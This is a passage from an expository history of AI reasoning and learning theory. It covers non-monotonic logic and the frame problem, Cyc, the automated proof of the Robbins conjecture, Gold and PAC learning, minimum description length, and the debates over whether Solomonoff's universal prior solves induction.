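This removes the contradiction, but the program can no longer deduce that an ordinary bird flies. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Defaults*, point out that the premises allow an interpretation in which Tweety is abnormal. To rule that out, somebody would have to state that Tweety is not a penguin, not an ostrich, not injured, and so on without end.

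In 1980 several researchers published non-monotonic logics, which can withdraw conclusions. Raymond Reiter's default logic adds rules such as:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

This means that if x is a bird, and assuming that x flies is consistent with everything else the program knows, the program concludes that x flies. The rule applies to Tweety until the program learns that Tweety is a penguin, which makes the assumption inconsistent. Checking consistency means showing that the opposite cannot be proved, and in first-order logic no procedure can always do that. Default rules can also conflict. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, there are two consistent sets of conclusions, and the logic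 provides no way to choose between them.

McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, took a different approach, in which a program conjectures that a property belongs only to the things that must have it. For a property P and premises A(P), it may add every statement of the form:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

In words, if some property Φ also satisfies the premises and everything with Φ has P, then everything with P has Φ. Let P be "is a block", and suppose the only premises are that A, B and C are blocks. Taking "is A, B or C" as Φ meets both conditions, so A, B and C are the only blocks. If someone adds the premise that D is a block, this Φ does not satisfy the new premises, and the conclusion no longer follows.

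McCarthy's 1980 version of circumscription does not show that Tweety flies, because it keeps all other properties fixed while it minimises abnormality. If "flies" is fixed as false for Tweety, then Tweety has to be abnormal. His 1986 version lets "flies" vary during the minimisation, so it follows that Tweety flies.

McCarthy illustrated the need for such conjectures with the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If someone proposes walking to a bridge, we object that the puzzle mentions no bridge, but nothing in it rules one out either. Circumscription supplies the missing assumption that there is no bridge. McCarthy rejected the suggestion that assigning bridges a low probability would work as well. He argued that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters, let alone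 given them probabilities.

These conclusions can be false even when the premises are true, so they are not deductive. They are not generalisations from observed cases either, because someone still has to tell the program that birds normally fly.

### The Yale shooting problem

The new logics seemed to offer a solution to the frame problem. A single default, that facts persist through events unless something is abnormal, could replace thousands of frame axioms:

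Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → Holds(f, result(e, s))

Here f is a fact, e an event and s a situation. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University tested this on a very short story. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots him. Shooting with a loaded gun kills, so it is an exception to the persistence of "alive". Nothing in the premises says that waiting unloads a gun, so the man should die. But minimising abnormality allows two outcomes:

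| | Intended outcome | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one exception to persistence | "alive" ends at the shot | "loaded" ends during the wait |

In the second outcome, the assumption that the man stays alive through the shot implies that the gun became unloaded during the wait. Each outcome has one exception that cannot be removed, so the logic can conclude only that the man is alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in default logic and in McDermott's own non-monotonic logic.

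One repair, by Yoav Shoham, was to prefer outcomes in which exceptions happen as late as possible, which leaves only the intended one. Hanks and McDermott noted that this would give the wrong answer if several years passed before the shot, since the gun would probably no longer be loaded. They also objected that researchers were now choosing a preference rule because it gave the answer they already wanted. They made the stronger claim that these logics were "inherently incapable" of such reasoning. A review of their later article, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, called that claim "at best, unproved" and questioned the axioms.

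Later solutions were more successful. In 1991 Reiter showed how to state in one axiom everything that can change a given property. A block is red after an action if and only if the action painted it red, or it was red before and the action did not paint it another colour. This method needs one axiom per property instead of one for almost every pair of action and property, and it works with ordinary deduction. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that Reiter's older default for persistence was suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it. Rules in a logic program run in one direction only, so the program cannot infer from the man's survival that the gun was unloaded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

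A philosophical difficulty similar to Goodman's puzzle about "grue" remains. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Turning the refrigerator off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. The assumption that most things stay the same is reasonable only for suitably chosen properties, and logic does not determine which properties those are.

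### McDermott's critique and its replies

McDermott had been a leading advocate of the logical approach. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), he argued that it had made little progress because so little everyday reasoning is deductive, even approximately. Its supporters hoped to write down what people know first and decide later how programs should use it. To do that, they needed to determine what a set of statements implies without running a program, and deduction is the only well-understood method. But people do not use deduction to work out that a car stalled because its tank is empty, or to think up a plan. McDermott thought the Yale shooting problem showed that non-monotonic logic had not managed to capture such reasoning either.

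Hayes replied with "A Critique of Pure Treason". He had argued since the 1970s that logic is valuable because it gives a machine's statements a definite meaning, and that it does not prescribe how a program should process them. On this view a program may guess or search in any way, as long as it is clear what state of the world its statements describe. Minsky had already made a similar attack in 1982, when he said that logic was unsuitable for common sense even in its non-monotonic form. McCarthy responded in *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) by applying circumscription to Minsky's own example, the flying bird.

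Hayes's defence keeps logic as a notation but gives up much of what made the Advice Taker attractive. If deduction does not determine what to do with the facts, someone has to write or train another program that does.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that machines mainly lacked the knowledge itself. In 1984, at a research consortium in Texas, he started Cyc, a project to enter common sense by hand. His staff wrote down what encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows it, such as the fact that dead people stay dead. They divided the statements into contexts to contain contradictions, so that vampires could exist in fiction but not in biology. They also added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules to limit the search, each faster on its own kind of problem than a general prover.

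Cyc grew to about 30 million statements. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 obituary of the project, it took some 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. In 1995 Lenat asked how far users would get with something simpler that lacked common sense, and said that experience would settle the question. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues consider it still open in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), but they also report great progress on many tasks that Lenat had planned for Cyc, including translation and understanding speech. They credit much of this progress to neural networks and to simpler databases of facts about people and places. Hand-entered common sense was therefore not necessary, at least for those tasks.

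*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls Cyc's results unimpressive for the resources it used. Outsiders could never test Cyc properly because the company behind it released only a small part of the knowledge base. Chaudhri and colleagues, many of whom work on knowledge representation, still see a need for knowledge that people can inspect, for instance in calculating income tax, where the rules are already written down, unlike most common sense.

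### The Robbins conjecture

In mathematics a prover can start with all the premises it needs. In the 1930s the American mathematician Herbert Robbins asked about an operation + and an operation n that satisfy three equations:

1. x + y = y + x
2. (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
3. n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

All three equations hold if + means "or" and n means "not", since "(x or y) and (x or not y)" is equivalent to x. Robbins conjectured that they imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, worked on the problem and gave it to students, but nobody solved it. Steve Winker later simplified the problem by proving that the conjecture is true if the equations guarantee two elements C and D for which C + D = C.

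In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, found them. The successful search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory. McCune's published proof ends with an equation that holds for every x:

(x + x) + n(n(x + x + x) + x) = x + x

Here C is x + x, and D is the long term after it. Together with Winker's theorem, this proves the conjecture.

EQP worked by replacing equals with equals, using a form of unification with the first two equations built in. This let it treat all 1,680 ways of ordering and bracketing a sum of five different terms as one expression, which saved a great deal of work. McCune also limited the length of the equations that the program could keep. This limit could cause EQP to miss a proof, but it did not affect the validity of any proof it found. Bar-Hillel's kind of objection did not apply to the result either, because no forgotten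 fact about the world could overturn it.

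## 1967–2011: computable theories of learning from examples

Solomonoff's convergence theorem concerns predictions that no computer can calculate exactly. Other researchers studied learners that a computer can run. To prove guarantees for these learners, they assumed more than Solomonoff did, either about the rule behind the data or about how the examples reach the learner.

### Gold's identification in the limit

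In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked when a machine can learn a language from examples. He treated a language as a set of strings. The learner receives an endless series of examples and, after each one, guesses which language they come from. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It may not know when it has reached that point. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote Gold's comparison with speakers of English, who may at any time find an error in their own grammar.

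One method is identification by enumeration, in which the learner lists all candidate rules and always guesses the first that fits every example so far. If the right rule is 500th on the list, the guess can change at most 499 times. The method works whenever a program can produce the list and compute each rule's answer to each example. It cannot work for all computable functions, because Gold proved that for any learning program there is a computable function about which it guesses wrong infinitely often.

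Li and Vitanyi show that enumeration is a computable approximation to Solomonoff induction. If each rule has a lower prior than the one before it, the most probable rule that fits the data is the first on the list that fits. But the order of the list can make the method very slow, because enumeration has to eliminate every wrong rule before the right one. If the right rule is number 2¹⁰⁰⁰, Solomonoff's prior still puts it near the front, since the number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has a short description.

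Enumeration may fail if the learner sees only correct sentences and nobody tells it which strings are wrong. Gold proved that no learner can then identify every language in a class that contains all finite languages and one infinite language. Consider languages whose only letter is *a*. Let L₁ contain just *a*, let L₂ contain *a* and *aa*, and so on, and let L∞ contain every string of *a*'s. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains the proof as a strategy for defeating any learner:

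1. Show the learner *a* again and again until it settles on L₁.
2. Add *aa*, and keep showing both strings until it settles on L₂.
3. Continue in the same way with L₃, L₄ and the rest.

If the learner never settles on some Lₙ, we can keep showing it the strings of Lₙ forever, so it sees every sentence of Lₙ but fails to identify the language. If it settles on each language in turn, it eventually sees every string of *a*'s, and so every sentence of L∞. But it changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails to identify L∞.

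A learner that always guesses the strings it has seen can identify every finite language from positive examples alone. Adding a single infinite language, such as L∞, the set of all strings of *a*'s, makes the class unlearnable, whatever the learner's memory or computing power. The class becomes learnable again if the learner also sees negative examples. It can guess L∞ until a string of *a*'s is marked as wrong, and from then on guess the strings marked as correct.

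Many cognitive scientists have read Gold's theorem as an argument that children must have innate knowledge of grammar, since they seem to learn mostly from correct sentences. Johnson found that writers on both sides had misunderstood it. The difficulty of learning a class of languages comes from how the languages overlap, but a common mistake is to think that complicated grammar makes a language unlearnable. If no two languages in the class share a sentence, one sentence is enough to identify the right language, however complicated its grammar is.

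### Probably approximately correct learning

Gold set no limit on how long a learner may take. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Leslie Valiant required it to finish in a polynomial number of steps. Li and Vitanyi explain that this meant giving up certainty and exactness, because a learner with limited time sees only some of the possible examples. Those examples may be unrepresentative, so the learner can succeed only with high probability. They may also leave out rare cases, so its rule may be only approximately right.

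*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the now-standard version of the model. An unknown rule from a known class labels each object "yes" or "no". The learner sees labelled objects, each drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution, and outputs a hypothesis. The hypothesis's error is the probability that it mislabels a new object from that distribution. A probably approximately correct (PAC) learner has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every rule in the class and every distribution.

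Suppose that 20 yes-or-no attributes describe a mushroom, which is edible exactly when it meets every condition in a rule such as "has gills and does not have a red cap". A learner can start with all 40 possible conditions, two for each attribute, and delete every condition that some edible example fails to meet. It never deletes a condition of the true rule, so it never calls a poisonous mushroom edible, though it may reject some edible ones.

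To find out how many examples are enough, let H be a finite set of hypotheses, and suppose that the learner picks one that fits all m examples:

1. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is greater than ε. It gives the right label for a random example with probability below 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so a bad hypothesis fits all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
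3. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
4. This is no greater than δ if m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If 100 bits are enough to write any hypothesis, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, and ln|H| is at most 69.3. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (69.3 + 4.6) / 0.05, or 1,479 examples. Reducing the risk of failure from 1% to one in a million takes 184 more examples. There are 3²⁰ possible rules for the mushrooms, since a rule can require, forbid or ignore each of the 20 attributes. With the same ε and δ, 532 examples are enough, although more than a million different mushroom descriptions are possible.

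The guarantee holds only if new objects come from the same distribution as the examples. Servedio compares a learner facing a different distribution to an animal that has learned which plants to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Solomonoff's theorem does not require the distribution to stay the same or the examples to be independent.

The bound also assumes that the learner can find a hypothesis that fits. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses is impossible, and for some classes there is probably no fast method. Valiant argued that if a cipher is secure even against attackers who can see encryptions of messages they choose, no efficient learner can work out the encryption function from examples, even though the function is easy to compute.

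Expressing a rule in a different form sometimes makes it easier to learn. It is NP-hard to find a rule of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)" that fits a set of examples. But any such rule is equivalent to "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)". A learner can quickly find a rule in this second form by treating each "or" pair as a new attribute and then deleting conditions as before.

### The "Occam's razor" theorem

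Anselm Blumer and colleagues showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a polynomial-time method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the data is also a PAC learner. The derivation above shows why short hypotheses help, since there are only 2^b hypotheses of b bits. Suppose that one of them fits 10,000 examples. With 99% confidence, its error is then at most:

| Length of the hypothesis | Bound on the error |
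|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.7% |
| 1,000 bits | 7% |
| 10,000 bits | 69% |

The last hypothesis is as long as the list of 10,000 labels, and the bound on its error exceeds the 50% error expected from tossing a coin. Kearns and Vazirani, in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, describe learning as compression of the labels. The hypothesis may grow with the number of examples, but it has to grow more slowly than that number.

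Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. Any PAC-learnable class has a compressing learner, provided that adding a list of exceptions to a rule always gives another rule in the class. If a rule mislabels only 1% of 10,000 examples, a list of 100 exceptions corrects it, and the corrected rule is often still much shorter than the list of labels. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed an unwanted dependence on δ from Board and Pitt's result.

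Tom Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) discusses whether such theorems justify a preference for simplicity. Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that they do not really depend on the rules being simple. The derivation supports him, because it uses only the number of hypotheses. Someone could choose 2¹⁰⁰ rules in advance, each with a shortest program of a million bits, and 1,479 examples would still be enough. Short programs are a convenient way to fix a small set of hypotheses before seeing the data, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the true rule to be among them.

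### Minimum description length

*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* notes that the Occam theorem applies to noiseless samples. Real data contain errors, and a rule that fits every error may predict badly. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, inspired by Solomonoff's ideas, is to choose the theory that minimises the sum of its own length and the length of the data when encoded with its help.

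Suppose that 1,024 bits alternate between 0 and 1, except for ten errors. Giving the position of an error takes 10 bits, and so does stating how many errors there are. With plausible lengths for the theories, the totals are:

| Theory | Bits for the theory | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 2 | 1,024 | 1,026 |
| The bits alternate | 20 | 110 | 130 |
| The bits alternate, with an extra rule that explains two errors | 50 | 90 | 140 |
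| A complete copy of the data | 1,026 | 0 | 1,026 |

The extra rule adds 30 bits and saves only 20, so under the principle the two errors count as noise. If the same rule explained four errors, it would save 40 bits and be worth adding.

Li and Vitanyi derive the minimum description length principle from Bayes' rule. The most probable hypothesis has the largest value of P(D | H) × P(H), and so the smallest value of −log₂ P(D | H) − log₂ P(H). With an ideal code, these terms are the lengths of the data and of the hypothesis. Solomonoff's prior would measure a hypothesis by the length of its shortest program, but no program can compute that length in general, so Rissanen used practical codes for particular kinds of hypothesis. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives a code that identifies the kth model on an infinite list in 2 log₂ k + 1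 bits. The thousandth model takes about 21 bits, which matter less as the data grow.

Li and Vitanyi report a small test on handwriting. One person drew each of 62 letters and digits three times, and a program stored points from the drawings as prototypes. Closely spaced points recorded every wobble of the pen, while widely spaced ones lost the shape. The total description was shortest at a spacing of 8 units. On 62 new drawings by the same person, the program recognised every character at spacings of 5, 6 and 7. Choosing the shortest description therefore came close to the best setting without separate test drawings, although one person's handwriting is weak evidence.

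Two-part codes are awkward for neural networks, whose theories consist of huge numbers of adjustable values. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that someone has to choose how precisely to write these values down, and that the choice affects the result. A prequential code avoids this problem because nobody has to send the model. The sender and the receiver train identical models on the labels sent so far and use the models' predictions to encode the next label.

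### Charging for running time

Minimum description length is practical when the theories come from a limited family. A search through all programs faces another obstacle, since some never stop and no general test identifies them. Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, gets around this by rationing time. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes the procedure:

1. Choose a time limit of t steps.
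2. Run each program p for t × 2^(−|p|) steps, so that each extra bit of length halves a program's share.
3. If no program has printed the data, double t and start again.

The search finds an l-bit program that needs T steps within a small constant multiple of T × 2^l steps. A 10-bit program that needs a million steps takes about a billion steps to find. A 15-bit program that needs a thousand steps takes about 33 million, so the search finds the longer but faster program first. The search needs no knowledge of the problem, but finding a 100-bit program is infeasible because 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰.

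Jürgen Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002) turned this kind of search into a prior. In phase i, every program p of up to i bits runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps. The prior of a string x is:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × Sᵢ(x), over all phases i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here Sᵢ(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs whose output begins with x in phase i. A program that takes twice as long to run produces x one phase later, so it contributes half as much.

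This makes the prior computable. Sᵢ(x) is never greater than 1, so all the phases after the 20th together add less than one in a million. The universal prior has no such limit on what late programs can add. But the speed prior still takes a lot of computation. A string with a prior of about 2⁻⁵⁰ needs more than 50 phases, and the 50th alone can take up to 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵. The speed prior is also based on the assumption that data rarely come from slow processes. When they do, a predictor using it learns more slowly than one using Solomonoff's prior.

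### A working approximation that learned games

Solomonoff induction only makes predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter describe AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which combines these predictions with a rule for choosing the best action. AIXI is also uncomputable, but Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Marcus Hutter and colleagues built a program called MC-AIXI-CTW that approximates it, which they described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011).

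MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and how far back it looks can depend on what those bits are. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and the number roughly squares with each further bit. Context tree weighting (CTW) averages over all of them without listing them. At each point where a tree could look one bit further back, it gives half the weight to stopping and half to continuing, so smaller trees have higher priors. Each new bit changes the calculation only at the points that match the most recent bits, which is six points for a depth of five. To choose an action, MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo (MC) sampling to generate possible futures from this model, and favours the actions that led to high rewards in them.

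The program was not given the rules of its games. It learned several small mazes, a three-card form of poker, tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. It came close to the best possible play in most of these tasks. In a version of Pac-Man that showed only the nearby surroundings, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are harmless. These problems were small, and a context tree of limited depth cannot represent a rule that depends on anything further back than that depth. Still, the experiment shows that an average over an enormous set of hypotheses, weighted towards simple ones, can guide a working agent.

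### No free lunch

All these methods favour some rules over others. In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert proved that no such preference helps on average over all possible functions. If every function is equally likely, and error is measured only on objects outside the training examples, all learners have the same expected error.

Suppose, for example, that a learner has not seen two of the mushrooms. Each may be edible or poisonous, so four functions agree with the examples. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both mushrooms under one function, about one mushroom under two, and about neither under the fourth. Averaged over the four functions, it is right half the time, and so is a learner that ignores the examples.

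The theorem is consistent with PAC learning, which starts with a restricted set of hypotheses. If H contained every way of labelling the million or so mushroom descriptions, the bound would rise from 532 examples to 14.5 million, far more than the number of descriptions. The theorem is also consistent with Solomonoff's. Choosing uniformly among all functions is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each label, and for a fair coin Solomonoff's predictions approach 1/2, the best any predictor can do.

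The usual reply is that real data do not come from a uniform choice among all functions. Data compression provides strong evidence for this. Under a uniform choice, a compression program chosen in advance would shorten fewer than one string in 2¹⁰⁰ by more than 100 bits, yet ordinary software routinely halves the size of long English texts.

But the evidence comes only from data that people have already observed, and concluding that the regularity continues is the step that Hume questioned.

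Rejecting the uniform average is also not enough to justify any particular learner. If a learner labels 90% of unseen objects correctly under some distribution over functions, reversing the labels of all the unseen objects gives another distribution, just as far from uniform, under which it labels only 10% correctly. The reply therefore needs the stronger premise that the learner's bias suits the world, whether that bias is a prior over programs or a neural network's tendency towards simple functions.

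## 1963–2026: does the universal prior solve the problem of induction?

Every learner needs a bias that suits the world. Solomonoff's prior has a very weak one, since it assumes only that some program, perhaps with random input, produces the data. Rathmanner and Hutter think this is weak enough, and conclude that Solomonoff solved inductive reasoning in much the same sense as classical logic solved deductive reasoning. Critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Some also argue that its guarantees are circular.

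### The case for the prior

A statistician normally starts with a family of hypotheses and may never detect a pattern outside that family, no matter how much data comes in. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable pattern, and the convergence theorem limits the total error on each one.

The prior also removes a difficulty with general laws. Suppose that a bag holds endlessly many beans, and that every share of white beans from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the first n beans are white, a rule due to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the next bean a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being white. The probability that the next k beans are all white is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After 1,000 white beans, this gives:

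| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| The next bean is white | 99.9% |
| The next 1,000 beans are white | 50% |
| The next million beans are white | 0.1% |
| Every bean is white | 0 |

The probability that exactly 100% of the beans are white remains zero after any number of white beans. The prior is spread evenly over infinitely many possible shares of white beans, so each exact share has a prior of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls this the zero prior problem. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), Hutter argues that Solomonoff's prior avoids it, because "always white" has a short program and therefore a positive weight. If that weight is only one in a million and the rest is spread evenly over the possible shares, a billion white beans raise the probability of the law to 99.9%.

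A statistician could repair this one case by hand. The universal prior makes the repair in advance for every computable law, including laws nobody has thought of yet. This helps when a scientist invents a theory to explain data already collected. An ordinary Bayesian then has to choose the theory's prior after seeing the data, but the universal prior fixed the theory's weight from the start, based on the lengths of its programs.

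### Reprogramming the toy machine

Those lengths depend on the machine. In the earlier example of ten zeros, a second universal machine swapped the lengths of the two programs, so that "all zeros" took 9 bits and "ten zeros, then ones" took only 3. This lowered the probability of another zero from 64/65 to 1/65. But if the 11th bit is still a zero, it rules out "ten zeros, then ones", and both machines then give a 12th zero a probability of 100%.

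With more than two programs, the correction may take longer, because the second machine might also have short programs for "eleven zeros, then ones", "twelve zeros, then ones" and so on. But it cannot keep predicting ones forever. On a run of zeros, M(x) never falls below 2⁻⁹, the weight of "all zeros". Each time a zero appears that had a probability of 1/2 or less, M(x) at least halves. Since M(x) starts at 1 or less, this can happen at most nine times.

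The invariance theorem allows much larger numbers. If the second machine needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to run the first machine's programs, "all zeros" may take 1,003 bits, and the second machine may fail to predict up to 1,003 zeros. There is no upper limit on how long an interpreter can be. For any finite data and any finite continuation, someone can design a universal machine whose prior gives that continuation a high probability. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls such machines "gruesome", after Goodman's "grue".

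Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. They suggest putting everything already known, perhaps all of science, in front of the data, so that the sequence is always long. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the measures of complexity per bit given by any two fixed machines converge as we collect more data, but that once the data are fixed, we can still find two machines that differ by as much as we like. Putting all of science in front of the data therefore does not rule out a machine designed to predict something absurd immediately afterwards.

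The problem is worse for an agent that chooses its own actions. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen machine can make any policy look optimal, as Young (2026) recounts in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. For example, the machine may give a large weight to the hypothesis that leaving a certain room leads to permanent disaster. The agent then stays in the room and never makes the observation that would correct the mistake.

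### The search for a natural machine

One remedy would be to find a universal machine that is natural in some objective sense. The physicist Markus Müller tried this in 2010 by letting universal machines simulate one another at random. An unnatural machine should be hard to simulate and so should rarely appear. If the process settled into fixed long-run frequencies, they would give every machine a weight that nobody had to choose. Müller proved that no such frequencies exist for the set of all machines. He concluded, "There is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence" (quoted in Sterkenburg 2016, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*).

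Young's paper, from August 2026, averages over machines and lets data change the average. Hierarchical Solomonoff induction starts with a hyperprior, which gives a weight H(U) to every universal machine U. The probability of a string x is then:

P(x) = Σ H(U) × M_U(x), over all universal machines U

M_U is the universal prior on machine U. After a complete sequence, each machine's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave that sequence.

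Suppose the two toy machines start with equal weights. After ten zeros, one gives a further zero a probability of 64/65 and the other 1/65, so the average is exactly 1/2. Now suppose the predictor has already seen a separate sequence of twenty zeros. The first machine gave that sequence a probability of 64/512 and the second 1/512, so their weights are now 64 to 1. If a new sequence begins with ten zeros, the probability of another zero is 64/65 × 64/65 + 1/65 × 1/65, or about 97%, because the predictor now relies mostly on the first machine. An ordinary Solomonoff predictor could also use earlier sequences by reading them as a single string, but it might then infer false patterns from their order.

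Young proves a bound on the error in terms of log loss. The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so it is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. If the hyperprior gives the true source a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the predictor's total log loss exceeds the source's by less than 100 bits. Over 10,000 sequences, that is an average of less than 0.01 bits per sequence.

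But the hyperprior is itself a choice. If it had favoured the second toy machine by 4,096 to 1, that machine would still have been ahead by 64 to 1 after the twenty zeros. Young also proves that the predictors obtained from all possible hyperpriors are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff predictors, so averaging over every universal machine gives the same prior as choosing some single machine. With this method, data can improve the choice, but the initial choice remains arbitrary.

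### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. Putnam required a universal method of induction to detect every computable pattern eventually, and also to be computable, since a procedure that can't be computed is hardly a method. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

The proof uses the construction that showed earlier why no program can compute M. A program runs the predictor and always prints the bit with the lower predicted probability, or 0 if the two are equal. Against Laplace's rule, the sequence begins:

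| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

Laplace's rule only counts ones and zeros, so it can't detect that the bits alternate. A better predictor could include alternation among its hypotheses, but the same construction would produce a different sequence on which that predictor also fails.

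This argument does not refute the universal prior, because the prior is not computable. No program can compute Solomonoff's predictor, so the sequence that defeats the predictor is not computable either. The convergence theorem therefore does not apply to that sequence. Solomonoff's predictor meets Putnam's first requirement but not his second.

Levin's version, a mixture of lower semicomputable semimeasures, seemed to offer a compromise, because a program can approach M from below. But this does not extend to the predictions, as Leike and Hutter proved, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. Suppose that a program could approach the predictions from below. Another program could then build a sequence as follows:

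1. Write ones until the first program confirms that the next 1 has a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because "all ones" is a computable pattern.
2. Write a 0 instead.
3. Return to step 1.

The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor assigns each of its infinitely many zeros a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the convergence theorem, so no program can approach the predictions from below.

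Programs can still approximate the predictions, but anyone who has to act must stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg also asks what Levin's class of semimeasures achieves once we give up computability, since a plain mixture of all computable probability distributions also detects every computable pattern, and its probabilities add up to 1.

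### Neth's dilemma

The two main objections to the universal prior are that the choice of machine is arbitrary and that the prior is uncomputable. Defenders' standard reply to the first is that different universal priors converge as data accumulate, and to the second that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these two replies do not work together.

The first answer relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two priors give probability zero to exactly the same events, their predictions converge, except on a set of sequences to which both give probability zero. Any two universal priors meet this condition, because each always gives at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other does.

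Computable approximations to the universal prior need not converge on the same predictions. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different sequences. For example, a predictor that treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin gives probability zero to an endless run of zeros. If the data are all zeros, it keeps predicting 1/2, while a predictor that gives "all zeros" some weight approaches certainty that the next bit will be zero. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have shown that disagreement can even grow. If one prior gives a positive probability to an event that the other rules out, the first must also give a positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same data.

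Restricting the approximations to those that exclude the same sequences would make them converge, but it would also rule out some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was designed to avoid.

A referee suggested to Neth that a person might hold the uncomputable prior and use approximations only for calculation, as one might use 3.14 for π. Neth doubts that a brain or a computer can hold an uncomputable prior, since it seems that any physical system can represent and act on only a computable one. Whether it can depends on the difficult question of what it means to have a prior. But even if the referee is right, a person's actual predictions come from the approximation, and two people with different approximations may still disagree forever.

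### Solomonoff's defence

Solomonoff knew both objections and regarded neither as a defect. In his 2003 lecture *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he compared the uncomputable prior to the square root of 2. The ancient Greeks found that no fraction equals it exactly, but people used approximations long before they properly understood the problem. He admitted that, although we can calculate how far 1.41 is from the square root of 2, we can never find a useful limit on how far an approximation is from the universal prior. He thought this rarely matters, because users want to know how well an approximation predicts, and they can test that on data. He also welcomed the consequence that scientists can never be sure they have found a final theory, calling it "a never ending source of joy in discovery".

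He had more trouble with the choice of machine. Sterkenburg quotes a later article in which Solomonoff recalls that he long considered this choice a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine. By 2003 he thought the choice was necessary because it brings in prior knowledge. He compared a person with no prior information to one with no food, water or air, who could do very little and would soon die. He called it a half-truth that one universal prior serves for all problems. Such a prior would work eventually, but on most problems its errors would shrink very slowly, so he recommended a different machine for each field.

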